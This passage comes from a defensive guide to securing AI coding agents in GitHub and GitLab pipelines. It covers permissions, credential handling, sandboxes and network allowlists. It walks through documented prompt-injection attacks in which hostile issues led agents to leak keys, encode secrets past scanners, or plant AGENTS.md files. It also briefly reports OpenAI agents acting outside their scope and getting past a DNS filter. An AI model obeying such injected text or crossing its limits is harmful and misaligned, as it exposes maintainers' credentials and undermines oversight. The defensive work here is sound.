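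If the reviewer needs the complete files, the workflow can place them in a separate directory and treat them only as data. For a fork's pull request under `pull_request_target`, the maintainers would have to switch off GitHub's fetching protection to do this. They would also have to make sure that no later step builds or tests anything in that directory and that the harness doesn't load instruction files from it. Because there is so much to get right, the text-only version is the better default. Workflows that start from a new issue don't have this problem, because they run on the default branch.

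### Plugins

A plugin is an add-on that gives an agent extra instructions or tools, and it runs with the agent's access. A careful team reviews a plugin once and then pins it, telling the harness to install only the exact version they reviewed. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on September 17, 2026, disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but did not check that the code they received was that version. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code while the pin still appeared to be in force.

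AIR told the four vendors in June, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). Their responses differed:

| Tool | Response at the time of disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google has deprecated the tool |

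For the first three, the attack works only if the code host allows branch names that resemble version identifiers. GitHub rejects such names, while Bitbucket and self-hosted servers allow them. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub cited this protection in its reply, and that the researchers objected because Copilot also supports repositories on other hosts. Installing Copilot plugins only from GitHub therefore avoids this version of the flaw, but teams that use another host remain exposed. Gemini CLI has a different version, which restricting the host doesn't fix.

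AIR sells products that screen plugins, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as severe, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its central finding. AIR stresses the danger to employees' computers, where Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. Pipelines are similarly exposed because a workflow that installs a plugin on a fresh runner reinstalls it in every job, so a substitution could take effect at the next run.

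Maintainers should list each plugin with its host and the version of the harness that installs it. The only complete fix, where one exists, is to update the harness. If there isn't one, maintainers can remove the plugin or, if the harness allows it, load a reviewed copy from their own default branch. If they load a copy, they have to add the plugin's updates to it by hand.

### The Cline incident

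Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with millions of installations. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added an issue triager built on Claude Code Action. The company's account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), explains that any GitHub user could start the triager by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands. The workflow's token could read the repository and edit issues but couldn't change code. Anyone who looked only at the token would have considered the workflow low-risk.

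The danger came from the default branch's cache, because at the time any workflow running on that branch could write to it, even if the workflow's file never mentioned caching. Cline's nightly release workflow, which held the credentials for publishing Cline's software, restored installed packages from the same cache. An attacker who controlled the triager's runner could plant altered packages in the cache and wait for the release workflow to run them.

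Willison describes both workflows as using the same cache key, the name under which a workflow stores its files. In Cline's account, the workflows didn't need to share a key, because an attacker could choose it. A reviewer of the triage workflow might therefore have found no reference to the cache.

In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, also noticed that the credentials for nightly releases could publish ordinary releases. The extension marketplaces tied each credential to a publisher, and npm tied it to a package that both kinds of release used. A map should therefore record what a credential can do, regardless of its name.

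Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the triager within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong npm token. The team checked its work on a management page that showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

On February 17, an unknown person used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only addition was an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. Cline's code editor extensions weren't affected.

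It is tempting to tell this as one continuous attack that began with an issue. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. The evidence for each link is uneven:

| Link in the chain | Evidence from Khan | Evidence from Rizwan |
|---|---|---|
| An issue could make the triager run commands | Reproduced in a copy of the repository, in every attempt | Confirms the settings and the vulnerability |
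| The cache led to the release workflow | Worked out from the workflow files; no demonstration against Cline | Confirms the shared cache; describes the attack as something that could happen |
| Somebody tampered with the cache | Found failed release runs from January 31 to February 3 that resembled the traces of his own testing tool | Credits him with finding these signs, without confirming a successful attack |
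| The same route yielded the npm token | Presumes so | Confirms that the token was exposed and still active; does not explain how the publisher got it |

The cache route is the most likely explanation. It fits an anonymous message Khan received on February 10, whose sender claimed to have working credentials. But neither account proves how the token was stolen, and Khan wrote that the triager was only the most obvious starting point. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* qualifies its description of the exploit with "reportedly", and the public evidence supports little more than that.

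Several controls could have broken this chain. A triager without a shell or file-writing tools couldn't have planted anything in the cache. A release workflow that built everything from scratch wouldn't have loaded the cache, though each build would have taken a few minutes longer. Testing the old npm token after the replacement would have shown that it still worked. Cline has since stopped using the cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials.

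GitHub now makes the Actions cache read-only for untrusted triggers, which would stop a triager like Cline's from writing to it. Trusted triggers, such as a push or a schedule, keep write access (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Maintainers can restore write access for an individual workflow, so the map should record any workflow where they have done so.

### The map for the example library

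The maintainers of the hypothetical library can now answer the five questions for their three AI tools and the weekly release. These answers describe the setup before they tighten any permissions.

| Workflow | Who can start it | Outside text the model reads | Tools and credentials | Output | Shared with other workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue triager | Anyone who opens an issue | The issue | Model key; token that can edit issues | Labels, applied by a script | Cache, read-only |
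| Pull request reviewer | Anyone who opens a pull request | The description and the edits | Model key; token that can comment | A public comment | Cache, read-only |
| Code-writing agent | A maintainer who assigns an issue | The issue, its comments, third-party code and plugins | Shell and file editing; model key; token that can create branches | A pull request | Cache, read-only; its branch, which the tests run |
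| Release | A weekly schedule | None | Registry credential | A published package | Cache, read and write; the default branch |

The maintainers can leave the triager open to everyone if they restrict its output. The script should accept only labels from a fixed list and take the issue number from GitHub's record of the event, so that the model's answer can't send the label to another issue. The worst result on this path is a wrong label on the attacker's own issue.

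For the reviewer, the maintainers choose `pull_request_target`, write a policy that permits it, and load the instruction file from the default branch. They send the edits to the model as text and never fetch the fork's code. A stranger can still influence the comment, and the job holds a model key that could leak through that comment.

Only a maintainer can start the code-writing agent, but its output can reach more than the other tools' output can. The agent opens its pull requests from a branch in the library's own repository, so GitHub's restrictions on `pull_request` runs from forks don't apply. The tests on those pull requests may therefore receive secrets that tests on a fork's code wouldn't. A hostile issue could lead the agent to write a test that reads those secrets, and the test would run before anyone reviewed it. The maintainers should give tests on the agent's branches no more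 access than tests on forks.

Two paths lead to the registry credential. The first goes through the cache, which workflows with trusted triggers can still write to. The maintainers can close this path by having the release build everything from scratch. The second goes through the default branch, and they can't close it without ending releases.

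## Limiting permissions and keeping credentials away from the tool

Once maintainers know what each workflow can access, they can remove any access it doesn't need. This protects them even when a prompt injection succeeds. They need to be careful, though, because a job gets its access from several places, each with its own settings.

### How a job gets its authority

GitHub divides the workflow token's permissions into scopes, such as `issues`, `pull-requests` and `contents` (the code). The workflow file can set each scope to read, write or none. If the file sets only some scopes, GitHub sets the rest to none. If it sets no scopes, the job gets the repository's default, which in older repositories may still allow writing to almost everything. Maintainers should therefore set the scopes in every workflow file.

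Scopes are fairly coarse, so a job that can comment on a pull request can also change its title or close it. Permission to propose a change can be dangerous even without permission to write to the default branch. Microsoft (2026) observed what looked like an attacker's trial run on a copy of a large documentation project. An AI tool there resolved new issues and could read files and open pull requests. An issue disguised as a feature request led the tool to propose a documentation page with hidden malicious code. The person who wrote the issue didn't need write access, although somebody would still have had to merge the pull request.

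Secrets can give a workflow access beyond what its token allows. Any workflow in a repository can use a repository secret by naming it, so anyone who can push a new workflow file to a branch can usually read every repository secret. An environment is a named group of secrets with rules attached. Environment secrets are safer because GitHub releases them only to a job that names the environment and satisfies its rules, such as running on the default branch or getting a maintainer's approval.

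Jobs that use cloud services can often avoid stored secrets through identity federation, which GitHub supports using a standard called OpenID Connect. The job obtains a signed statement from GitHub that identifies its repository, branch and workflow, and sends it to the cloud provider. If the statement matches a rule set by the maintainers, the provider returns a short-lived credential. The job needs the `id-token: write` permission, which doesn't allow changes to the repository despite its name. An agent in a job with that permission could obtain a credential in the same way.

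Permission to publish a package comes from the registry. Traditionally, a maintainer creates a registry token and stores it as a secret, and anyone who obtains the token can publish from anywhere. npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, also accept a job's signed identity. The maintainers tell the registry which repository and workflow file may publish, so nobody has to store a token.

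GitLab differs in two ways. Its job token acts with the rights of the person who started the pipeline, within a limited set of operations, so an agent can do more when a maintainer starts it than when an occasional contributor does. GitLab also passes ordinary CI/CD variables, where its users usually store passwords, to every job in the pipeline by default, whether or not the job needs them. GitLab (2026) concedes that this default inverts the principle of least privilege, which is to give each program only the access it needs.

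### Where credentials end up on a runner

Credentials are most commonly kept in environment variables. A program normally inherits the variables of the program that started it, so a key meant for the agent's harness can also reach every command the agent runs.

Credentials also end up in files. GitHub's checkout action, which fetches the code, leaves the workflow token on disk by default so that later steps can push changes. Older versions wrote it to a configuration file in the `.git` folder. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, GitHub Actions Token Leak* warns against uploading a whole copy of a repository because that folder can contain tokens. Newer versions use a temporary file elsewhere. This prevents the accidental upload, but any program running under the same user account can still read the file.

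Harnesses often strip credentials from the environment variables they pass to the agent's shell. But the parent process still holds the model key, because the harness needs it to call the model. Microsoft found that this left the key exposed in Claude Code Action. The action could run the agent's shell commands in a sandbox without the credentials, and it removed credentials automatically in workflows that outsiders can start. However, the agent's file-reading tool ran inside the harness's own process, outside the sandbox. In a laboratory test, Microsoft used hostile text to get the agent to read the model key with that tool. The text also bypassed the model's tendency to withhold keys and GitHub's filter for known credential formats.

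Anthropic fixed this on May 5, 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it, by blocking the tool from a set of sensitive system files. This closes the route Microsoft found, but the harness still holds the key, so another unrestricted tool might expose it again.

Scanning for credentials helps only after they have leaked. In November, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a feature that scans a workflow's logs for secrets when the run completes. Maintainers learn from an alert which credential to revoke, but in a public repository a stranger may have read the log first.

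### The April 2026 disclosure

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed attacks on AI tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. In each attack, text in an issue or pull request led the agent to collect credentials on the runner and send them through GitHub, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive them. The details below come from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

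| Tool | Credentials exposed | Did a maintainer have to act? | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Model key and workflow token | No | Rated the flaw critical and blocked one system command |
| Gemini CLI Action | Model key | No | Added protective instructions to the prompt |
| GitHub Copilot agent | Four credentials, including the workflow token and a Copilot token | Yes, by assigning the issue to Copilot | Called it a known architectural limitation |

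None of these responses took the credentials out of the agent's reach. Google's is the weakest because it only adds more text to the prompt. Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic should have given its reviewer only the tools a security review requires. He thought the attack would still work in principle with different wording, but he hadn't tried a full bypass of the fix.

In the Copilot case, several protections failed together. GitHub filtered the environment variables that reached the agent's shell, scanned for secrets and restricted the network. But the filter left the full set of variables in the parent process, where the agent found them. The scanner didn't recognize the credentials after the agent encoded them. The credentials then left in an ordinary push to the repository, which the network rules have to allow so the agent can deliver code.

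All three companies paid bounties, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that none had published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that scanners use to warn about a known flaw. A team that waits for such warnings before updating its tools would have unknowingly stayed on a vulnerable version.

### GitLost and the danger of read access

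Even with a read-only token, an agent that can read private files and post in public can publish those files. Levi demonstrated this in *GitLost* in July 2026 with GitHub Agentic Workflows, which was then in preview. The system became generally available on October 28, according to Rojas's *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (2026).

Levi works for Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents. The workflow he attacked had four relevant settings:

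- It started when somebody assigned an issue.
- The agent read the issue's title and body.
- The agent could reply with a public comment.
- The agent could read other repositories in the organization, including private ones.

Levi opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent then copied a private repository's README file into a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them after trying several wordings. He used Noma's own test repositories, so the demonstration didn't expose another organization's files.

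The attack required access to other repositories but not this particular trigger, since Levi found that other events worked too. GitHub's workflow token covers only one repository, so the agent must have had another, broader credential. With only the workflow token for the public repository, it could have published only what was already public. Preventing the agent from commenting would also have blocked this route, but then the tool couldn't reply.

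SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* lists Noma's recommendations, including giving agents minimal permissions, limiting what they post publicly, and cleaning user input before they read it. The first two address the cause, but cleaning the input is less dependable here because the hostile text was a plausible request in plain English.

Accounts conflict on whether GitHub updated its documentation in response. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub hadn't added Noma's proposed documentation note about sharing keys between repositories and hadn't answered questions from The Register. Forkast reported that GitHub did update its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but issued no advisory, CVE or public statement. GitHub may have made the change after the first report appeared.

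Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's system, but it is at least as much a dangerous configuration that a team could recreate on another platform. If an agent needs a credential besides the job's own token, the team should limit that credential to named repositories. GitLab offers personal access tokens limited to specific projects and operations, and GitHub offers a similar kind. An agent that needs to read private repositories should work on private issues and post its answers there.

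### Removing credentials in order

Microsoft recommends that no AI workflow combine all three of these: processing untrusted input, reaching secrets or sensitive systems, and changing anything or communicating externally. This rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers damage to the code. The hypothetical library's reviewer must read strangers' pull requests and its comments must be public, so the maintainers should keep secrets away from it. They can do this in six steps, starting with the easiest.

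1. **Give the agent's job a read-only token.** The workflow file should start with no permissions and add only the read scopes the job needs. If the agent's answer has to become a comment or a label, a separate job without AI can write it.
2. **Leave no credentials behind after checkout.** Setting `persist-credentials: false` stops the checkout action from leaving the token on the disk. Later steps then can't push changes unless the workflow gives them a credential, and a reviewer never needs to push.
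3. **Keep release secrets out of any job that runs an agent.** A stored registry password belongs in an environment that only the default branch can use. The maintainers should also keep it out of jobs that test the code-writing agent's branches.
4. **Use short-lived credentials tied to one workflow.** The rule at the cloud provider or registry should name the release workflow. A rule that names only the repository could give a credential to any workflow there with permission to request an identity statement. A short lifetime limits later misuse but doesn't stop an attacker who acts immediately. After the switch, the maintainers should revoke the old token and test that it no longer works.
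5. **Keep release jobs away from shared caches.** As the Cline incident showed, a separate cache key isn't enough. On GitHub, the dependable choice is a release job that restores no cache at all. The maintainers should also check the actions that install programming languages, since some of them can turn on caching without a line in the workflow that mentions it. GitLab keeps separate caches for protected and unprotected branches by default, although jobs on protected branches still share files with each other.
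6. **Put the model's key in a proxy.** A proxy is a small program between the harness and the model's vendor. The harness sends its requests without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards them to that vendor only. A hijacked agent can still run up charges while the job lasts, so the proxy should limit spending, but the agent can't take the key away with it.

The first three steps mostly take a few lines in a workflow file. The proxy takes the most work, and its benefit depends on where it runs. If the agent can run commands as an administrator on the same machine, it may be able to read the proxy's memory or settings, so the proxy has to run on another machine or the agent has to run inside a sandbox.

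Microsoft also advises using a separate key for each workflow and environment. If the reviewer's key leaks, the maintainers can then revoke it without stopping the triager. Microsoft further advises watching the provider's records for traffic spikes and unfamiliar addresses.

### The reviewer's workflow file

The file below applies these steps to the library's reviewer. The program `tools/review` and the proxy are invented for this example. The program sends the edits and the library's instruction file to the model, gives it no tools, and saves the model's answer as text.

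```yaml
name: AI review
on: pull_request_target       # uses the default branch's copy of this file
permissions: {}               # start with no permissions

jobs:
  review:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: ai-review    # holds the model key; default branch only
    permissions:
      contents: read          # fetch the library's own code
      pull-requests: read     # read the proposed edits
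    services:
      model-proxy:            # adds the key to requests for the model
        image: ghcr.io/example-library/model-proxy:1.0
        ports: ["8080:8080"]
        env:
          MODEL_KEY: ${{ secrets.REVIEW_MODEL_KEY }}
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7        # the default branch, not the fork
        with:
          persist-credentials: false     # leave no token on the disk
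      - name: Save the edits as text
        run: gh pr diff "$PR" > edits.txt
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}  # the next step doesn't get this
          PR: ${{ github.event.pull_request.number }}
      - name: Ask the model for a review
        run: ./tools/review --url http://localhost:8080 edits.txt > review.md
      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@v4
        with: { name: review, path: review.md }

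  comment:                    # no AI and no model key in this job
    needs: review
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      pull-requests: write    # post the comment
    steps:
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@v4
        with: { name: review }
      - name: Post the review
        run: gh pr comment "$PR" --body-file review.md
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
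          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
          PR: ${{ github.event.pull_request.number }}
```

The `ai-review` environment needs a rule in the repository's settings that restricts it to the default branch. Otherwise, a workflow on another branch could reference the environment and get the key. Workflows triggered by `pull_request_target` can still use the environment because GitHub runs them on the default branch.

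A stranger who manipulates this reviewer can affect only the wording of one comment. The model has no tools it could use to look for the proxy's key, and the job that can write to pull requests never runs the model. The comment could still be wrong or contain a harmful link, so the job that posts it should check the text first.

The proxy in this file runs on the same machine as the reviewer, and the runner's software handles the key when it starts the proxy. This setup is acceptable only while the model has no tools. If the maintainers give the reviewer a shell to run tests, they will have to redesign the job, because a one-line change in `tools/review` could expose the key to it again.

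### Scoped secrets and GitHub's roadmap

GitHub's March 2026 security roadmap for Actions, its pipeline service, includes planned controls that would make some of this simpler (GitHub, 2026). The most relevant is scoped secrets, which would tie a secret to a particular workflow, branch or environment, so that a modified or unexpected workflow wouldn't receive it. According to the roadmap, anyone who can write to a repository can currently manage its secrets too, and GitHub plans to separate the two permissions.

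| Planned control | Target for general availability | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for who and which events can start workflows | Late September | Actor rules added in June; default block on `pull_request_target` due December 2 |
| Lockfiles for workflow components | Late September | Generally available since October 28 |
| Scoped secrets | Late September | No launch announcement found |
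| Separate permission to manage secrets | Late June to late September | No launch announcement found |

Maintainers should check their own settings before relying on either of the last two. Environments can already restrict a secret by branch, which is part of what scoped secrets would add. They can't by themselves restrict it to one workflow file, so a second workflow on the default branch could name the same environment. The roadmap also includes a network firewall for GitHub's runners, with a preview due between late September and late December.

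Lockfiles matter for permissions because a workflow component runs with whatever access its job has. A reference such as `actions/checkout@v7` points to a label that the component's owner can move to different code. With a lockfile, GitHub runs the exact version that the maintainers recorded, and administrators can require lockfiles across a repository or organization (GitHub, 2026). GitHub (2026) cautions that locking doesn't determine whether a component is safe, so somebody still has to review it first. In the reviewer's workflow, a lockfile would fix the checkout and artifact actions, but the maintainers would have to pin the proxy's image separately.

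GitLab has its own form of scoped secrets, Secrets Manager, which became generally available in October with version 19.5 for customers on its two paid plans, Premium and Ultimate (GitLab, 2026). A job receives a secret only if its configuration declares the secret and the job meets the secret's conditions, such as running on a protected branch and deploying to production. GitLab also records which job read each secret. After a compromised dependency has run in a pipeline, the team can use that record to decide which credentials to replace, where previously it might have had to replace them all.

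GitLab writes each secret to a temporary file and gives the job only the file's location. This reduces accidental exposure in crash reports and child processes, but an agent in that job could still open the file. GitLab advises security teams to assume that a job's agents will use any credential they can access. Teams on GitLab's free plan can mark a variable as protected, which limits it to protected branches and tags, and can also restrict it to a named environment. If the registry password is only marked as protected, an AI job on a protected branch would receive it along with the release job. Adding the environment restriction limits the password to jobs that name that environment, so the AI job shouldn't name it.

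## Sandboxing the tool and restricting its network access

The hypothetical library's maintainers made the reviewer safe by taking away its tools, but a code-writing agent needs a shell. They can instead run the agent in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach.

Many harnesses have a command filter, which compares the text of each command with a list before running it, but the text often gives little idea of what the command will do. An allowed `npm test` command, for example, runs whatever `package.json` defines as the test, and the agent may have just edited that file. An instruction in the prompt is weaker still, because it works only if the model obeys it. With a sandbox, the operating system enforces the limits while the program runs, so they hold whichever command the model chose, as Anthropic points out. The agent can still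 do damage inside the sandbox, for instance by deleting a test, so somebody has to review what it produces.

### Four layers of isolation

Maintainers can isolate the agent in a process, a container, a virtual machine or a whole runner. An important difference between these options is whether the agent shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files, memory and devices.

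| Layer | What it isolates | What it shares with its host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on one process | The files and addresses available to that process and any it starts | The kernel and, often, most readable files | Some programs don't work inside it |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and the network | The kernel | Somebody has to build and update its image |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system with its own kernel | The hardware and the software that divides it up | More memory and a slower start |
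| Fresh runner for each job | Each job from earlier and simultaneous jobs | Caches and artifacts that jobs exchange | Each job sets up its software again |

Claude Code and Codex can use operating system features to restrict single processes, which takes little setup. The main difficulty is compatibility. Docker, the most common container software, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database drivers can't connect from inside it. The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's file and web tools run outside it, as do local MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools. Microsoft used the file-reading tool, which was outside the sandbox, to expose a model key. Maintainers can cover everything by running the whole harness in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

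A container covers the whole harness, but a flaw in the shared kernel could let a program escape. gVisor, an add-on for containers, reduces this risk by handling most of the requests a program would otherwise send to the kernel. It slows some programs, especially those that open many files. Maintainers can also undo a container's protection by giving it access to Docker's control socket, which Anthropic warns effectively grants access to the host. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* nevertheless tells users to share that socket if they run the tool in one container and want it to start a second one as the sandbox. An attacker who took over the outer container could then reach any credentials on the runner.

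Virtual machines don't share the host's kernel, although they still depend on the software that runs them. They can also start quickly; Anthropic reports that Firecracker, which runs very small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Docker sells virtual machine sandboxes that limit the agent's access to the host's files to the workspace and a shared store of skills. Local MCP servers still run on the host, so an agent with access to one can use it to bypass the sandbox.

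GitHub's single-use runners protect other jobs from a hijacked agent, but they don't separate the agent from the credentials in its own job or limit where it can connect. A pipeline therefore needs another boundary inside the runner. A container is often enough, because an escape reaches only a machine that GitHub discards after the job. On a self-hosted machine that runs many projects' jobs, an escape could affect all of them, so a virtual machine for each job is worth the extra overhead.

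These layers don't always work together. In a container without special privileges, commands in Claude Code's Linux sandbox can fail with an error. By default, Ubuntu 24.04 and later also block a feature the sandbox needs. A missing package is more dangerous, because Claude Code then runs its commands without a sandbox unless the maintainers set `failIfUnavailable`. Codex's sandbox may also fail in a container. In that case, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises users to rely on the container and switch off Codex's sandbox inside it. It also warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

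### File rules

Sensible file rules make the system read-only except for one workspace where the agent can write. They also block changes to configuration files inside that workspace, because a harness or another program may later act on those files outside the sandbox. For example, a command that could edit Claude Code's settings could add a hook, a script that the harness runs with full access.

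Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its own settings and hooks, and to the hooks and configuration of Git, the program that records the repository's history. Maintainers can't exempt any of these paths without turning off all the file rules. Codex makes the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only. Neither vendor's documentation lists the instruction file at the top of the repository, CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, as protected, so maintainers have to protect it themselves.

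An agent with limited write access can still read secrets. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer by default, including credential files. Maintainers can block reads of the home directory and then allow the project folder again. If an agent only has to analyze code, they can also make the workspace read-only, but they should first check it for stray configuration files that contain passwords.

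### Network rules

The safest network rule is no access. Agents usually need the project's dependencies, but a workflow can install these before the agent starts. In OpenAI's hosted version of Codex, a setup phase has network access and any secrets it needs, and the agent then starts without the secrets and, by default, offline. A malicious package could still steal a secret during setup, so the separation protects only against the agent.

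The harness still has to contact its model. In the local versions of Codex and Claude Code, the harness does this from outside the command sandbox. If the whole harness runs in a container without network access, the maintainers can connect it to a proxy on the host through a socket, a special file that two programs use to exchange data.

If the agent must reach other services, the maintainers can list the permitted destinations in an egress allowlist. A proxy outside the sandbox usually enforces the list by refusing connections to any other destination. Some programs ignore the environment variables that direct them to the proxy and try to connect directly. The sandbox therefore has to remove every other route, as Claude Code's does on Linux, so that these connections fail.

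Most proxies can't read encrypted traffic, so they check the host name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to use an allowed name to reach a different host. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check the full address and contents of each request. But its certificate must be installed in the agent's environment, and the proxy becomes a sensitive system because it handles any credentials in the traffic.

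Proxies can also log requests. GitHub's cloud agent reports each blocked address on the pull request, along with the command that tried to reach it. Maintainers should log permitted requests too, because data can leave through an allowed destination without triggering a block.

### Leaks through allowed destinations and name lookups

An allowlist limits which services an agent can contact but usually can't restrict whose account it uses there. GitHub, package registries and sites for sharing AI models let anyone with an account upload files, so an attacker could use an account on an approved service to collect stolen data. Even a download can carry data out, because the request includes a file name, which can contain stolen data.

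SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that researchers at Novee Security extracted data from a Claude Code workflow by encoding it in requests to a repository they controlled on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Blocking the site would have stopped this, as would a proxy that permitted only the files the workflow needed, but a rule that allowed the whole site couldn't have.

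The same weakness applies to the allowlist that GitHub enables by default for its cloud agent. It covers the main package registries and public container registries such as Docker Hub, which makes installing dependencies convenient but is too broad to prevent secrets from leaking. Maintainers can replace it with their own entries. A domain entry allows all of its subdomains, while a URL entry allows only one path on one host, so URL entries are better for services that many people share. An internal package mirror is safer still if it holds a fixed set of packages. A mirror that fetches missing packages from the public registry would pass on the requested names, which could contain secrets.

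Name lookups need their own control because they can leak data even when a firewall blocks the connection. Before a program connects to a host, it usually asks the domain name system (DNS) to translate the host's name into a numerical address. That request can reach a server run by the domain's owner, so data hidden in the name can leave the sandbox. The sandbox should block direct lookups, and the proxy should look up only permitted names. In a container with networking switched off, lookups fail along with all other network traffic.

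Whoever controls an allowed domain can also make it resolve to a private address inside the organization's network. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, such as the one from which cloud machines obtain credentials, but it accepts an allowed name that resolves to an address on the organization's private network. Codex's network proxy blocks names that resolve to either kind of address. OpenAI calls this check "best-effort" and recommends additional controls at a lower level of the network for anyone who expects hostile DNS.

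### What the vendors switch on by default

The table lists the defaults in each vendor's documentation as of the date shown. Gemini CLI's file and network entries are for its built-in macOS sandbox.

| Tool | Date | Boundary at the start | Where commands can write | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | October 21, 2026 | Sandbox off | Once on: the working directory and a temporary one | Once on: no hosts without approval |
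| Codex, local version | June 7, 2026 | Sandbox on | The workspace, including temporary directories | None |
| Gemini CLI | August 20, 2026 | Whole-process sandbox off | Once on: the project directory | Once on: unrestricted |
| GitHub's cloud agent | August 25, 2026 | Firewall on | The firewall sets no file rules | GitHub's own hosts and the recommended allowlist |

Codex has the strictest defaults, but teams can easily loosen them too far. If a team turns on network access but not the proxy that applies the domain rules, Codex's commands can connect anywhere.

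Several of these defaults also assume a person is present. Claude Code normally asks before a command contacts a new host or runs again outside the sandbox. Teams that run it unattended may choose a mode that skips permission prompts, which allows both actions without asking. Setting `strictAllowlist` blocks new hosts, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents the retry outside the sandbox. OpenAI lets its employees' Codex agents contact expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An unattended pipeline has nobody to give that approval, so the equivalent is to refuse unfamiliar destinations.

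GitHub's firewall applies only to programs that the agent starts through its shell tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that run before the agent, and GitHub acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. In April 2026, GitHub added organization-wide controls (*Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026), but by default the firewall is still configured separately for each repository. An organization that depends on the firewall should enable it for every repository, prevent repositories from turning it off, and stop them from adding their own allowed destinations.

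### Configured limits that did not hold

Novee's findings, which Help Net Security reported in July 2026, show why maintainers can't judge a sandbox from its settings alone. Gemini CLI let maintainers list the shell commands it could run, but it ignored the details of that list in `--yolo` mode, which runs commands without asking. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a rule that appeared to permit only the harmless `echo` command permitted any command.

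The same advisory covers a flaw in how Gemini CLI handled its working folder. When it ran without a user present, it automatically trusted the folder and loaded settings and environment variables from it. If the folder contained a stranger's pull request, the stranger could use those variables to run code.

Google fixed both problems in version 0.39.1. Gemini CLI now applies the command list in `--yolo` mode, and unattended runs load a folder's configuration only if the maintainers have marked the folder as trusted. The trust change is sound, but it can break existing workflows, and maintainers can reverse it with one environment variable. According to the advisory, they should set that variable even for untrusted input, after hardening the workflow. A maintainer in a hurry might set it and skip the hardening. Workflows that specify an older version don't receive the fixes until somebody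 updates them.

Novee found an attack on Codex that could succeed even with the sandbox working as intended. OpenAI used Codex in its own repository to look for duplicate issues, running the agent more than once in a shared workspace. A hostile issue could lead one run to write an AGENTS.md file, which the next run loaded as trusted guidance. The sandbox allowed the write because the file was inside the writable workspace.

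Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that OpenAI separated the stages and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. These changes protect OpenAI's repository but not other projects that built similar workflows. Those projects can protect themselves by starting each stage from a clean copy of the default branch and passing only the necessary data between stages. Anthropic released several patches for its own flaws and assigned a CVE. SC Media reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

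Meged, who led the attacks, told Help Net Security that harnesses should recheck trust whenever a later component uses something, because an early decision may no longer be valid.

Agents can also cross a boundary without an attacker. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that one of its agents had posted publicly on GitHub, which was outside its permitted scope. The Press Trust of India reported that in September another OpenAI agent got past a DNS filter during a training run and queried an outside chatbot.

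### Settings for the example library

The library's maintainers run the code-writing agent in a container on a fresh runner. The steps below assume a JavaScript library. Earlier steps in the same job have fetched the default branch without leaving a token on the disk, saved the issue's text in `task.md` and started the model proxy. The agent's container image is invented for this example.

```yaml
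- name: Install dependencies before the agent starts
  run: npm ci --ignore-scripts
- name: Run the agent in a container
  run: |
    docker run --rm \
      --network none \
      --read-only --tmpfs /tmp --env HOME=/tmp \
      --user "$(id -u):$(id -g)" \
      --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
      --memory 4g --pids-limit 512 \
      --volume "$PWD:/work" --workdir /work \
      --volume "$PWD/.git:/work/.git:ro" \
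      --volume "$PWD/.github:/work/.github:ro" \
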